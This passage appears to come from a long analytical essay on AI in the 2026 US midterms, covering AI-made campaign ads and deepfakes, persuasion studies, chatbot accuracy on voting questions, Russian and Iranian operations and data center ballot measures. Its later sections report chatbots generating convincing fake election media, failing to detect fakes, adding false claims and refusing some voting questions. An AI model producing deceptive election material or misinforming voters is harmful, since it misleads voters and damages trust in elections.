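However, campaigns can learn only if they find out which ads worked, and an election result is a very poor guide to that. A consultant who copied the 2026 winners and avoided what the losers did could easily drop a good ad and keep a bad one.

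There is also some reason to doubt that the narrowly targeted ads predicted in NPR's radio version would make a big difference. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) cites a study of 59 randomized experiments, which found that the effects of political ads are small "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". If an ad moves different kinds of viewers by about the same small amount, a campaign gains little by choosing who sees it. But AI would also let a campaign make a different ad for each group, and the 59 experiments don't rule out that this would work better.

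### A good ad in a bad year

Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, could be added to Gizmodo's list of losing candidates. Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, described a video showing Hilton as a gladiator wowing a crowded coliseum. His loss is little evidence that the video failed, because he was a Republican running in California in a Democratic year and would probably have lost with any video.

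A candidate can lose even if her AI-generated ad gains her votes, so a list of candidates who used AI and lost doesn't show that their ads failed. Suppose that a Republican would normally win her district with 52% of the vote against a single Democratic opponent, but a national swing lowers her share by six points. She would get 46% and lose by eight points. If she runs an AI-generated ad that persuades one voter in 200 to switch to her, she gets 46.5% and loses by seven.

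Now suppose a Democrat in an identical district runs a clumsy AI-generated ad that loses him half a point. The swing lifts him from 48% to 54%, the ad reduces that to 53.5%, and he wins comfortably. Judging the two ads by the election results would lead to the wrong conclusion about both.

The Republican's ad would have changed the winner only if she would have received between 49.5% and 50% of the vote without it. With a six-point swing against her, her normal share would have to be between 55.5% and 56%. Few districts fall in that range, so even if every Republican AI ad in the country had worked as well as this one, almost all the winners would have been the same.

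To find out whether AI made an ad more effective, researchers have to compare the ad with a conventional one that makes the same points. An AI-generated ad may gain votes compared with running no ad simply because it is an ad.

A first step could be to compare similar races in which campaigns did and did not use AI. If the half-point effect in the example were typical, Republicans with AI ads would have lost 5.5 points since the last election, and Republicans without them would have lost six. But campaigns choose whether to use AI, which could bias the comparison. Candidates who expect to lose may take more risks with their advertising, and then they would do worse than other candidates even if the ads helped them. If well-funded campaigns use AI more, the ads could look more effective than they were.

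There are also too few races to detect a small effect. Candidates' results vary around the national swing because of scandals, money and local issues. If, for example, the standard deviation of that variation were four points, researchers would need about 1,000 races with AI ads and 1,000 without them for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect. The House has 435 seats. If 100 of those races had AI ads and the rest did not, the smallest effect researchers could reliably detect would be about 1.3 points.

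Random assignment would remove the bias, and using enough small areas could also make the sample large enough. A campaign could divide a state into several hundred areas, randomly assign each to get the AI-generated ad, a filmed ad with the same script, or neither, and then compare the votes in each group. But few campaigns would leave a third of their voters without ads just before an election. Most researchers instead run online surveys, randomly assigning participants to see different material and asking their opinions straight afterwards. These surveys can isolate an immediate reaction, but they can't show whether it would last until election day, given everything else a voter sees.

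### Deepfakes of James Talarico

James Talarico won in Texas after his opponents used deepfakes against him for most of the year, which looks like strong evidence that deepfakes don't work. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an 85-second video in which a realistic synthetic Talarico read out and commented on old social media posts that the real Talarico had written. According to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico*, the video carried an "AI GENERATED" label that critics thought was easy to miss.

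In June a conservative nonprofit called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated ads about Talarico within several days. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, described one in which he is dressed like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music* and sings about transgender children. In another he is a disheveled street preacher with a sign that reads "God is nonbinary". By 22 June the ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so probably fewer people saw them there.

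Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee, also used AI against Talarico. Kight (2026) reported in *The brutal 2026 attack ads even rivals had to respect* that Paxton's team had shown an AI-generated Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon.

Talarico won despite the deepfakes, but they may still have lost him votes. Nobody can observe what his margin would have been without them. Democrats also took Senate seats in Mississippi and Kansas, which are normally at least as Republican as Texas, so a Democratic victory in Texas needs no special explanation. The ads may also have done harm that opinion polls don't measure. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told Tuquero that candidates would have to spend time answering false stories instead of getting their own message out.

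Other targets of deepfakes lost. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) mentions a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who blamed his defeat partly on a deepfake ad. His case is no better evidence than Talarico's. Candidates have an interest in how people explain a result. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) note that the targets of deepfakes often call them decisive, while the beneficiaries play them down.

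The most useful comparison for Paxton's AI-generated ad would be an ad that simply quoted Talarico. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to use the quotes alone and avoid the risk of being associated with an unpopular technology. An experiment with both versions of the ad could have tested her prediction and would have cost very little compared with a Texas Senate campaign.

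Party strategists seem to have admired other ads more. Several Republicans pointed Kight to a "brutal" series against Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, about lawsuits against patients with overdue medical bills. Strategists from both parties named an ad about a pardon vote by Pete Ricketts, the former governor of Nebraska, as one of the most damaging of the campaign. Kight doesn't describe either as AI-made and discusses AI attack ads separately, as a "new frontier". Democrats won Marshall's seat, but by the reasoning above, that doesn't prove the ads against him worked.

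### Experiments with AI-made political material

Experiments offer better evidence that deepfakes can damage the politicians they depict. *Beyond Credibility* (2025) reports an online experiment with 802 participants that compared three ways of attributing the same false message to one politician: a deepfake, a crudely edited video and a video presented in a false context. Participants did not find the deepfake very credible, but it still worsened their view of the politician.

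*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), published in Communication Research, tested for longer-term effects with three-wave experiments in the United States and the Netherlands. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) summarized a study from the same journal, which found that deepfake videos reduced support for the candidates they targeted and that fact-checks did not fully reverse the loss.

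A possible explanation, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios, is that people who watch a public figure do something bad may be left with bad feelings about that person even if they know the scene is synthetic. If so, an ad can hurt its target without deceiving anyone. Michael Lee's pretzel pictures of Jessica Bichler could have changed people's opinions of her even though he was right that nobody would believe them.

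The effects also vary a great deal. Gillian Murphy and colleagues in Ireland asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing fakes he could of Irish politicians. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reported the results from 443 participants. A video made with a paid service reduced their willingness to vote for Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, by 23%, and an audio-only fake reduced it by 31%. These figures are drops in survey ratings, so they don't mean that Harris would lose 23% or 31% of his voters. Fakes of Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, had no effect on voting intentions.

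The Irish fakes also weren't consistently more effective than the same false stories in plain text. If a written lie can do about as much harm, most of the damage probably comes from the accusation itself. But participants in an experiment have to look at whatever the researchers show them. On a phone, an AI-generated ad showing Talarico singing may reach people who would scroll past a paragraph about him, and the experiment wouldn't measure that advantage.

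Amacher and colleagues, at Utah Valley University, tested AI video that made an ordinary political argument. They asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure about federal housing assistance, showed each one of four videos at random, then asked the same questions again. The videos were either real or AI-generated, and argued either for or against the measure. Opinions changed by similar amounts after the real and the AI-generated videos, and the researchers concluded that deepfakes influence potential voters "just as effectively as real media".

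The study supports a weaker claim than that. Every participant watched a video, so it can't show how much of the change came from the videos, and people often answer a question slightly differently the second time anyway. The researchers also measured change without regard to direction, so a participant who switched sides because a video annoyed them counted the same as one it persuaded. With about 316 people watching each type of video, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be a large gap between two versions of a political ad. It does suggest that viewers did not react very differently to AI-generated speakers, which might be enough for a campaign that wants to save money on filming.

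The largest effect on candidate choice comes from *Machine Influence* (Jain, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Brandeis University that tested campaign flyers made with ChatGPT on 868 American adults. The flyers raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 9.6). Jain used a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between profiles whose features vary at random. Participants in such a survey have little else to go on, while most real voters know the candidates' parties and already prefer one. The effect could therefore shrink to almost nothing in a Senate race, and a flyer is also very different from a televised deepfake.

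A test of commercial ads comes closest to a comparison between AI and conventional production. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a study in which two Syracuse University professors and the research firm Ipsos showed 10 human-made and 10 AI-generated ads to 3,000 US consumers. On average, the AI ads were about 14% less effective in the short term and 17% weaker at building long-term brand value. Only 25% of viewers could identify an AI-made ad with some confidence, so dislike of AI probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

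The AI ads in that study did best when they presented a clear problem and its solution, and worse when they had to tell a story. Many attack ads are similarly direct, so the gap might be smaller in politics. The study's design may also have favored the human-made ads, because the researchers based the AI versions on creative briefs derived from the brands' original spots. Adam Peruta, one of the Syracuse professors, advised advertisers to keep testing whether their ads persuade anyone, as they have done for decades. Campaigns still learning to use AI could do the same before 2028.

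Studies of persuasion by chatbots address a different question. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their attitude to a political issue from 0 to 100, then either talked with an AI model or read a single message written by one, and rated the issue again. Unlike an ad, a chatbot can answer a person's particular objections, so a large effect from conversation would reveal little about television ads. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a much longer field experiment on covert persuasion. Its result is a reason to be cautious about opinion changes measured within minutes, but it doesn't show that AI-generated ads failed.

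### The Democratic bet on a backlash

Some Democrats expected AI-generated ads to hurt the party that ran them. On 24 October, Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quoted a Washington Post report that Democrats were "shunning" such ads and using the Republican ones to portray Republicans as "a party that doesn't care about the truth and can't be trusted". "Shunning" was a little strong, since Democrats and their allies also ran some AI-generated ads, but the parties did differ in their use of them.

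The best experimental support for the bet comes from tests of AI disclaimers. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* describes a New York University experiment with about 1,000 people and fictional candidates, in which attack ads with a disclaimer hurt the sponsor's image more than the target's. The disclaimer itself may cause part of that harm, because a consultants' study reported in Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* found that disclaimers made viewers more suspicious even of ads without AI content. Most of the AI-generated ads that the Wesleyan researchers had found by September had no disclaimer, so many viewers never saw the warning that caused the backlash in these tests.

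*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) provides the main evidence against the bet. In June 2024, the researchers recruited 4,451 Americans in roughly equal groups of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, others read about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, and a control group received no information. Democrats and Republicans who read about their own party's conduct were more likely to see a violation of campaign norms, but they did not rate their party any lower. Independents did not significantly change their ratings of either party, and further statistical tests ruled out a substantial change in any of the three groups.

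In a separate survey of 1,199 people by the same researchers, about 68% still said that using deepfakes against an opponent violated norms. People can evidently disapprove of what a party does without liking the party less, at least when they have already rejected the alternative.

These results don't settle what happened in 2026. Participants read short descriptions instead of seeing an ad, and they did so more than two years before the midterms, when AI was less of a political issue. People who already despised a party may also have had little room to rate it lower. The experiment measured attitudes to parties, and a voter could punish a candidate for a nasty ad without changing their view of the party. But the Democrats' bet was partly about the Republican Party's reputation, and the results are evidence against that part of it.

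In another of the team's experiments, with 1,985 participants, reading about deceptive AI in campaigns did raise support for a complete stop to AI development and use, from 29% in the control group to 38%. If real ads have a similar effect, Republicans may have paid for ads that made their own AI policy less popular without measurably harming the party.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* cites Jungherr and colleagues for the view that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change opinions of a candidate. The study of 1,985 people doesn't support the claim about trust in elections, because information about deceptive AI had no significant effect on whether participants thought elections were fair.

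Ads can backfire. In Ohio, Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor, ran one that featured the estranged mother of his Democratic opponent, Amy Acton. Kight reported that members of both parties condemned it, that Ramaswamy eventually pulled it off the air, and that one internal Republican poll showed Acton's lead growing by six points after it ran. Kight does not describe this ad as AI-made either. A single internal poll is thin evidence, since Acton's lead could have grown for other reasons, but it does compare support before and after the ad. The Republican defeat in November is weaker evidence of a backlash against AI ads, because a half-point effect in either direction would be hard to detect within a six-point swing.

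The evidence therefore does not fully support NPR's headline. AI-generated ads clearly did not protect Republicans from the national swing. Some deepfakes probably lowered opinions of the politicians they depicted, but there is no good evidence that they did so more than conventional attack ads would have. Nobody has identified a race in which an AI-generated ad changed the winner. The ads could still have moved the vote by a point or less in either direction, and in most races the results would not have shown it.

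## Deception, foreign propaganda and chatbot errors

Before the midterms, the worst fears about AI were of anonymous fakes, foreign propaganda, fabricated evidence of fraud, and chatbots giving voters the wrong date or polling place, rather than of ads that campaigns paid for openly. A month before the vote, The Fulcrum warned that AI disinformation could be one of the biggest threats to the election.

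The researchers who met at Georgetown University just before the vote discussed several of these fears. Bode and Groome drew three takeaways from the meeting: election officials need more help to deal with AI, AI can give voters accurate information but often doesn't, and AI may change how researchers measure public opinion.

### How many people asked chatbots

Estimates of how many Americans used AI to learn about the election differ by a factor of more than two. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) put the figure at 8% of adults, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people between 12 and 18 October. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 21% of adults said they had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn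 about a candidate or ballot issue.

Both figures can be right. Pew asked what people were doing in mid-October, while AP-NORC also counted people who only intended to use AI. Someone who planned to ask ChatGPT about the judges on the ballot the night before voting would be in AP-NORC's 21% but not in Pew's 8%. Pew also asked specifically about chatbots, and a person who reads the AI summary above Google results may well call that using AI without thinking of it as a chatbot. Pew's question covered any information related to the elections, which is broader than what AP-NORC asked about, so the difference in subject can't explain why Pew's figure was lower.

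Other surveys fall in between. According to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of registered voters said in May that they planned to get information from chatbots. The share was 21% among those under 35 and 8% among those over 65. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* gives a range of 10 to 15% for recent surveys. Some people surely first asked a chatbot in the last two weeks of the campaign, after Pew's interviews, and others who had planned to ask never did. The share who had asked a chatbot by election day was therefore probably above 8% and well below 21%.

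Even 8% of American adults is more than 20 million people. But NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reported an estimate, from research for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, that chatbots get 650,000 questions about politics every week. At that rate, 20 million people would need about seven months to ask one question each, so the estimate either covers only a narrow class of questions or is far too low.

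Most of the questions seem to be simple requests for information. Jonathan Nagler, who co-directs New York University's Center for Social Media, AI and Politics, told the Georgetown meeting that between 5 and 18% of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political. Users asked for facts, such as the election date, much more often than for judgments, such as whom to vote for. Pew's respondents mainly wanted to learn about candidates and issues or to check facts. *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports that, among polled voters who had used or might use AI for political information, 44% wanted summaries of news or political topics and 43% wanted to check claims.

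Some voters ask chatbots which candidates share their values. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed one of them, a man named Johnson, who for years had read his local newspaper in print to work this out. Using a chatbot instead made him feel "a bit lazy", and he doubted that everything in its answer was correct.

### How often the answers were right

Kevin Greene, who leads a Princeton project on information integrity, tested chatbots and AI search summaries on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Bode and Groome reported that most answers were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, though some models refused to answer.

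ISD, a research organization that studies disinformation, got much worse results from six models. Its *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), published in September, rated 89% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accurate, specific and complete, the highest share of the six. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 84%. The other four scored far lower, with Grok 4.3 at 66%, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 at 64%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 63% and Meta's Muse Spark at 61%. The six scores average 71%.

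Much of the difference comes from the scoring. ISD required complete answers, and found that another 16% of responses were accurate but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline or the ways to prove one's identity. Including them raises the average to about 87%, not far from Greene's range. ISD's standard is more useful for a voter who is told the right registration deadline but not the identification rules, and then arrives without the right document.

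A simple average across models gives DeepSeek as much weight as ChatGPT, although far fewer American voters probably relied on it. DeepSeek also had the worst problem with old information, drawing on past elections in 20% of its responses to English prompts. Companies replace their models every few months, so a score from the summer may not reflect the answers voters got in the last week of October, especially if they used a free version.

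Some questions are also much harder than others. The date of a federal election is the same everywhere, but ISD notes that procedures differ between states and often between counties, and can change between elections. A test with many questions about mail ballots in particular counties will produce more errors than one mostly about when the polls close. Muse Spark got even the election date wrong twice, giving it as 4 November, a day late.

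Both Greene and ISD found that chatbots were less accurate in Spanish, with ISD reporting a 16% decline on general questions. In Greene's tests, accuracy did not drop in the same way in Chinese, so the explanation can't simply be that models work best in English. Random errors might take about the same number of votes from both parties, but errors concentrated in Spanish mostly affect Spanish-speaking citizens.

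Chatbot accuracy seems to be improving. *AI and Elections*, by States United, a nonpartisan group that supports state election officials, examined the free version of ChatGPT and Google's search AI. According to CyberScoop, users in six swing states collected nearly 1,000 responses in two rounds, in 2025 and 2026. Answers had become more accurate but were still incomplete and inconsistent. The tools sent voters to official state websites less than half the time, and States United complained that they often relied on crowdsourced sites. A link to the state's own page would let voters catch many of the remaining errors.

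The States United team also tried Google accounts with a history of visiting websites that cast doubt on elections, to see whether the answers differed. Three other researchers, Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, are studying how answers vary between users. They told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. If the variation is large, a single percentage for each model may not show that some kinds of users get much worse answers than others.

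General tests of chatbots' political information are not a reliable measure of how well they give voting instructions. Forum AI, a company whose experts judged more than 12,500 responses from four popular chatbots, counted a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet as a fault. A response can have either fault and still give the correct polling place address.

None of these tests can show how many people failed to vote because of a chatbot. For that to happen, someone has to ask about voting procedure, get an answer that is wrong in a way that matters, and not check it in time. If a tenth of Pew's 20 million users asked one question about procedure, and Greene's error rates applied, between 100,000 and 160,000 of them would have received a wrong answer. Many of those errors would have been harmless, and some voters would have noticed in time. But an error probably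 did stop somebody from voting, without anyone intending it, and it's hard to see who would have recorded it.

Better data might fix much of the problem. The Stanford team is working with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose AI assistant uses local ballot and election data to answer voters' questions. The researchers plan to compare the assistant with leading general-purpose models on accuracy, neutrality and the kinds of questions each will answer.

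### Fraud rumors and fake pictures

Chatbots handled conspiracy theories better than many people had feared. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six of them between February and August 2026: Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Perplexity's Sonar. Ahmed (2026), a member of the team, described the work in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. The researchers used the biographies and social media feeds of people who deny election results to write queries containing false claims, then checked whether the chatbots would agree. All six declined to agree every time, even under pressure. The models ISD tested also rarely endorsed false claims.

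The rebuttals contained some mistakes. Claude correctly rejected the idea that bribing a single election worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A voter who believed this and later saw a count without observers could mistake it for fraud.

The same chatbots were bad at recognizing AI-made media. The researchers gave them fake images, audio and video about elections and asked whether the material was authentic. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves. The chatbots still failed when the team repeated the test after a California law took effect requiring companies to attach information about an image's origin and offer free detection tools.

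This is a serious weakness if more than 40% of politically curious AI users want help with fact-checking. A chatbot would probably have given a sound answer to a voter who typed in a familiar rumor about voting machines, but if the voter had uploaded a fake photograph of ballot fraud, it might well have said the photograph was real.

Every image, audio or video tool in the study also produced convincing false material about elections. Safeguards had changed by October. ChatGPT had begun to answer such requests with obvious cartoons, but Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. In Blizovsky's terms, these results are evidence only of capability, because test material that is never published can't deceive voters.

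### Russian and Iranian operations

There is better evidence that foreign operators actually used AI, although the known cases were small. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people to malign Senate candidates* (2026), an Associated Press story published by MPR News in late October, described videos against two Democratic Senate candidates. One imitated a newscast and attributed an invented allegation against Sherrod Brown of Ohio to his former intern Haya Akbik. In the other, a supposed former student of James Talarico made a confession to the camera.

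Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who analyzes deepfakes, concluded that someone had probably used AI to make or alter both videos. He called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake" and thought the Talarico video was probably generated. Darren Linvill of Clemson University attributed them to Storm-1516, a Russian network that had targeted Kamala Harris and Tim Walz in 2024. The new videos resembled the network's earlier ones, and the accounts that shared them had shared Storm-1516 material before. This evidence makes Russian responsibility likely but not certain. The Russian Embassy did not immediately comment, and it has denied interfering in earlier elections.

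X removed the original posts and suspended the accounts, but copies were still online a week before the election, some with hundreds of shares. The openly sponsored deepfakes of Talarico had received 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June. Shares and impressions measure different things, but nothing suggests that the Russian videos reached an audience nearly as large as the one American sponsors had bought.

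The videos harmed at least one person, whether or not they affected anyone's vote. Akbik told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up" and that her reputation was at stake. Discussions of whether a deepfake "worked" tend to leave out people like her who were not candidates.

Also in October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT. According to Ahmed, the operatives invented seven journalists, wrote articles in their names and placed almost 100 of them in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Linvill said the articles seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

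The Iranian articles show that AI can help with old methods of propaganda, but they are poor evidence of an attack on the midterms. The Brown and Talarico videos are much better evidence. OpenAI can also see only what people do with its own products, so its reports would not include operators who run a downloadable model on their own computers.

### What election officials lack

Local officials have to correct false information about voting, whatever its source. At the Georgetown meeting, Lia Merivaki, a political scientist at Washington State University, presented survey data showing that these officials worry most about inaccurate election content from AI and the damage that AI-generated material could do to public trust. They regard that trust as their most valuable asset, and they can't control chatbots' answers about their counties.

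AI could also help election officials, for example by quickly producing voter information for a particular jurisdiction. But Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology described a wide communication gap between officials and AI companies. Many offices don't have access to useful tools, and some that do lack the skills or time to use them. There is no federal law on AI in elections, so Merivaki advised state and local governments to make their own rules. Linzer called the situation a patchwork problem that companies, civil society groups and officials can solve only by talking to each other.

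Lawrence Norden, who runs the Brennan Center's elections program, said in an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that more federal money would not necessarily help now. After Russia tried to break into election systems in 2016, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) offered election officials training and free services, and the government supported a center where they could share information about threats. The Trump administration has removed much of this support and has itself spread false claims about elections. Norden said many officials no longer trust the federal government and would refuse its help. State administrators at a summer conference broadly agreed that the states had filled the gaps well enough to be ready for November, though with enormous effort.

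In earlier elections, CISA publicly identified some videos as Russian disinformation. It did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the Brown and Talarico videos, and Linvill, a university professor, was the one who publicly attributed them to a Russian network. He may well be right, but county clerks need to know about a fake on the day it appears, and few counties can expect a professor to investigate it for them.

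### No confirmed repeat of the New Hampshire call

Journalists and researchers do not appear to have confirmed any deepfake from the final weeks that told Americans to stay home or misled them about how to vote. The closest case was in Fulton County, Georgia, where some voters received false texts about changes to polling places, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Midterm Polls* (2026), another Associated Press story. Election watchdogs did not know who had sent the texts or whether the sender meant to deceive anyone. The texts were not deepfakes and could have been written without AI.

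Other rumors on election day also had ordinary origins. After a ballot scanner broke down in Westchester County, New York, people online claimed that Democrats or their allies were suppressing Republican votes. The local Republican congressman said there had been "no shenanigans".

Alexander concluded five days after the vote that AI had not played a major role through deepfakes or "epic amounts of disturbing content". He presented this as an early impression, saying he had not learned a lot yet. His conclusion fits the known cases of anonymous fakes and foreign propaganda. It fits less well with the roughly one hundred sponsored ads containing deepfakes of real politicians that the Wesleyan researchers had found by mid-October, unless "major" refers to the ads' effect rather than their number.

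Last-minute fakes had appeared in earlier elections. The Ash Center's *The apocalypse that wasn't* describes a fake recording about election manipulation that went viral days before Slovakia's 2023 election, and a call in New Hampshire that imitated Biden's voice. It was unclear whether the Slovak recording had any effect, and the New Hampshire call didn't seem to have made much difference. The public soon learned about both fakes.

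The absence of a known case is stronger evidence against a fake that reached many people than against one that reached few. Suppose that one recipient in 1,000 recognizes a false message and reports it to an official or a journalist. The chance that nobody reports it is less than 1% if 5,000 people receive it, but about 60% if only 500 do. This assumes that people decide independently, which members of a closed chat group may not. A statewide robocall in the last week of October would therefore almost certainly have come to light, but a few hundred calls in one town could easily have gone unnoticed and still mattered in a race for county clerk.

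A lack of reports is stronger evidence against large efforts to misdirect voters than against convincing smears. Voters who go to a false polling place find out when they get there, and some of them complain. But people who believe a fake recording of a candidate may never learn the truth, so more convincing fakes lead to fewer reports.

Someone also has to collect the reports and establish that AI was involved. According to Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, several groups tried to track AI content in elections in 2024, including the New York University team, Wired, Rest of World, the German Marshall Fund and a group at Purdue University. Each used its own method, and the researchers still considered a comprehensive collection exceedingly difficult to build. With less federal help for local officials in 2026, a small fake was even more likely to remain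 local news or go unreported.

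## Whether voters asked for AI to be regulated

The morning after the vote, Brad Carson, co-founder of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the boldest claim about AI policy. He told Axios that voters had "sent a clear message that they want rules for AI and data centers", as Curi (2026) reported in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*. Carson has a stake in that reading because he also speaks for Public First, a super PAC network that spent heavily on candidates who favor AI safeguards.

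The argument for a mandate is that the public told the new Congress to regulate AI, because towns voted against data centers, candidates who criticized technology companies won, and candidates funded by the AI industry lost. Wright made a version of this argument in Gizmodo. Chow made the weaker claim in TIME that the backlash had helped shape key races. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, concluded for the left-leaning site The Intercept that people hate data centers. Truthdig's *AI’s No-Good, Very Bad Election* (2026) reported that voters had rejected Silicon Valley's building plans "from sea to shining sea". These last three claims could all be true even if hardly anyone voted to have AI regulated.

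### The data center votes

Voters sided against data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a tally for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have allowed or supported them.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
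|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, in some places only on large sites | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month pause on construction | 3 | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory vote in favor of data centers | 7 | Defeated |
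| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Defeated |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Defeated |
| Review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Defeated |

The industry's only win was a modest one in Harwood, where 430 people voted and roughly three in four opposed making large industrial projects go through a public hearing and an outside review. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the ballot text did not contain the words "data center".

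Lundry built a separate tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), and puts the score at 46 of 47. Most of the difference seems to come from Maine, where he counted seven construction pauses and Ballotpedia counted three and a partial ban. The argument holds with either tally.

These were local votes, and the places that held them were unusual, since a town that is happy with its data center, or has never been offered one, has little reason to hold such a vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February, and angry residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. About 80% of voters chose to overturn them, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. By Lundry's count, all the measures together drew roughly 260,000 votes, well under 1% of those cast nationwide.

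But opposition went well beyond the towns that voted. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cited an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. So most towns would probably vote no, though the average margin would probably be smaller than in the 40 victories.

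Opposition to local data centers is weaker evidence of what voters want from national policy. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 65% opposed data centers in their own town and 52% opposed them in the state, but voters split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centers nationally. Someone who accepts that the country needs data centers but wants them built elsewhere would vote for a local ban and might well oppose a federal one.

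Restricting data centers is also different from regulating the AI models that run in them. Voters in Conneaut and Defiance, Ohio, banned sites that use more than 25 megawatts of power, but those bans don't affect whether a company must test a model before releasing it. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traced the local votes to anger over utility costs and pollution. In a late October survey by TrueDot, 23% of registered voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, and 15% named harms from AI. OpenAI paid for that survey and would presumably prefer that voters worry about bills rather than AI, but other polls also found widespread concern about bills.

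Opinions on data centers and AI regulation have also moved separately. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), based on a summer survey of 1,320 adults, found that opposition to a local data center had risen 12 points in four months, to 61%. The share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68% over the same period. If growing fear of AI had caused the rise in opposition to data centers, that share should have risen too.

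Still, some of the hostility to data centers is hostility to AI. Brent Buchanan, the Republican pollster who runs the research firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the centers would be used for surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who appeared with Buchanan at the Newsweek event that Mills reported on, also thought that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers, though he warned against dismissing their complaints about water and electricity as irrational.

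### Candidates who ran against the industry

The best case for a mandate comes from three governors' races. Democrats won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long Republican control, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that all three winners had platforms that took a hard line on data centers. According to Mansoor, all three also promised to pause new construction. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa said she would keep a pause in place until the legislature dealt with the effects on water, electricity, air and property rights. These governors can fairly say that they promised a policy and won, but that policy was a pause on building data centers in their own states, which is different from regulating AI models.

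The promise did not necessarily win them the election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor whom Hinojosa beat, had also endorsed an "audit" of data center development by the autumn. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) described how Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, put new restrictions on data centers after his Republican opponent called him too friendly to technology firms. Both men changed course in the same direction, but only Shapiro was reelected, as one would expect from the national swing to the Democrats.

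Candidates for Congress attacked data centers too. Sherrod Brown, who won back a Senate seat in Ohio by about five points, ran ads calling Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her. *The AI Election* (2026), published just before the vote by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, found ads critical of technology companies in 136 federal and gubernatorial races. The ads cost about $60 million. The group had found two such ads from 2020 to 2024.

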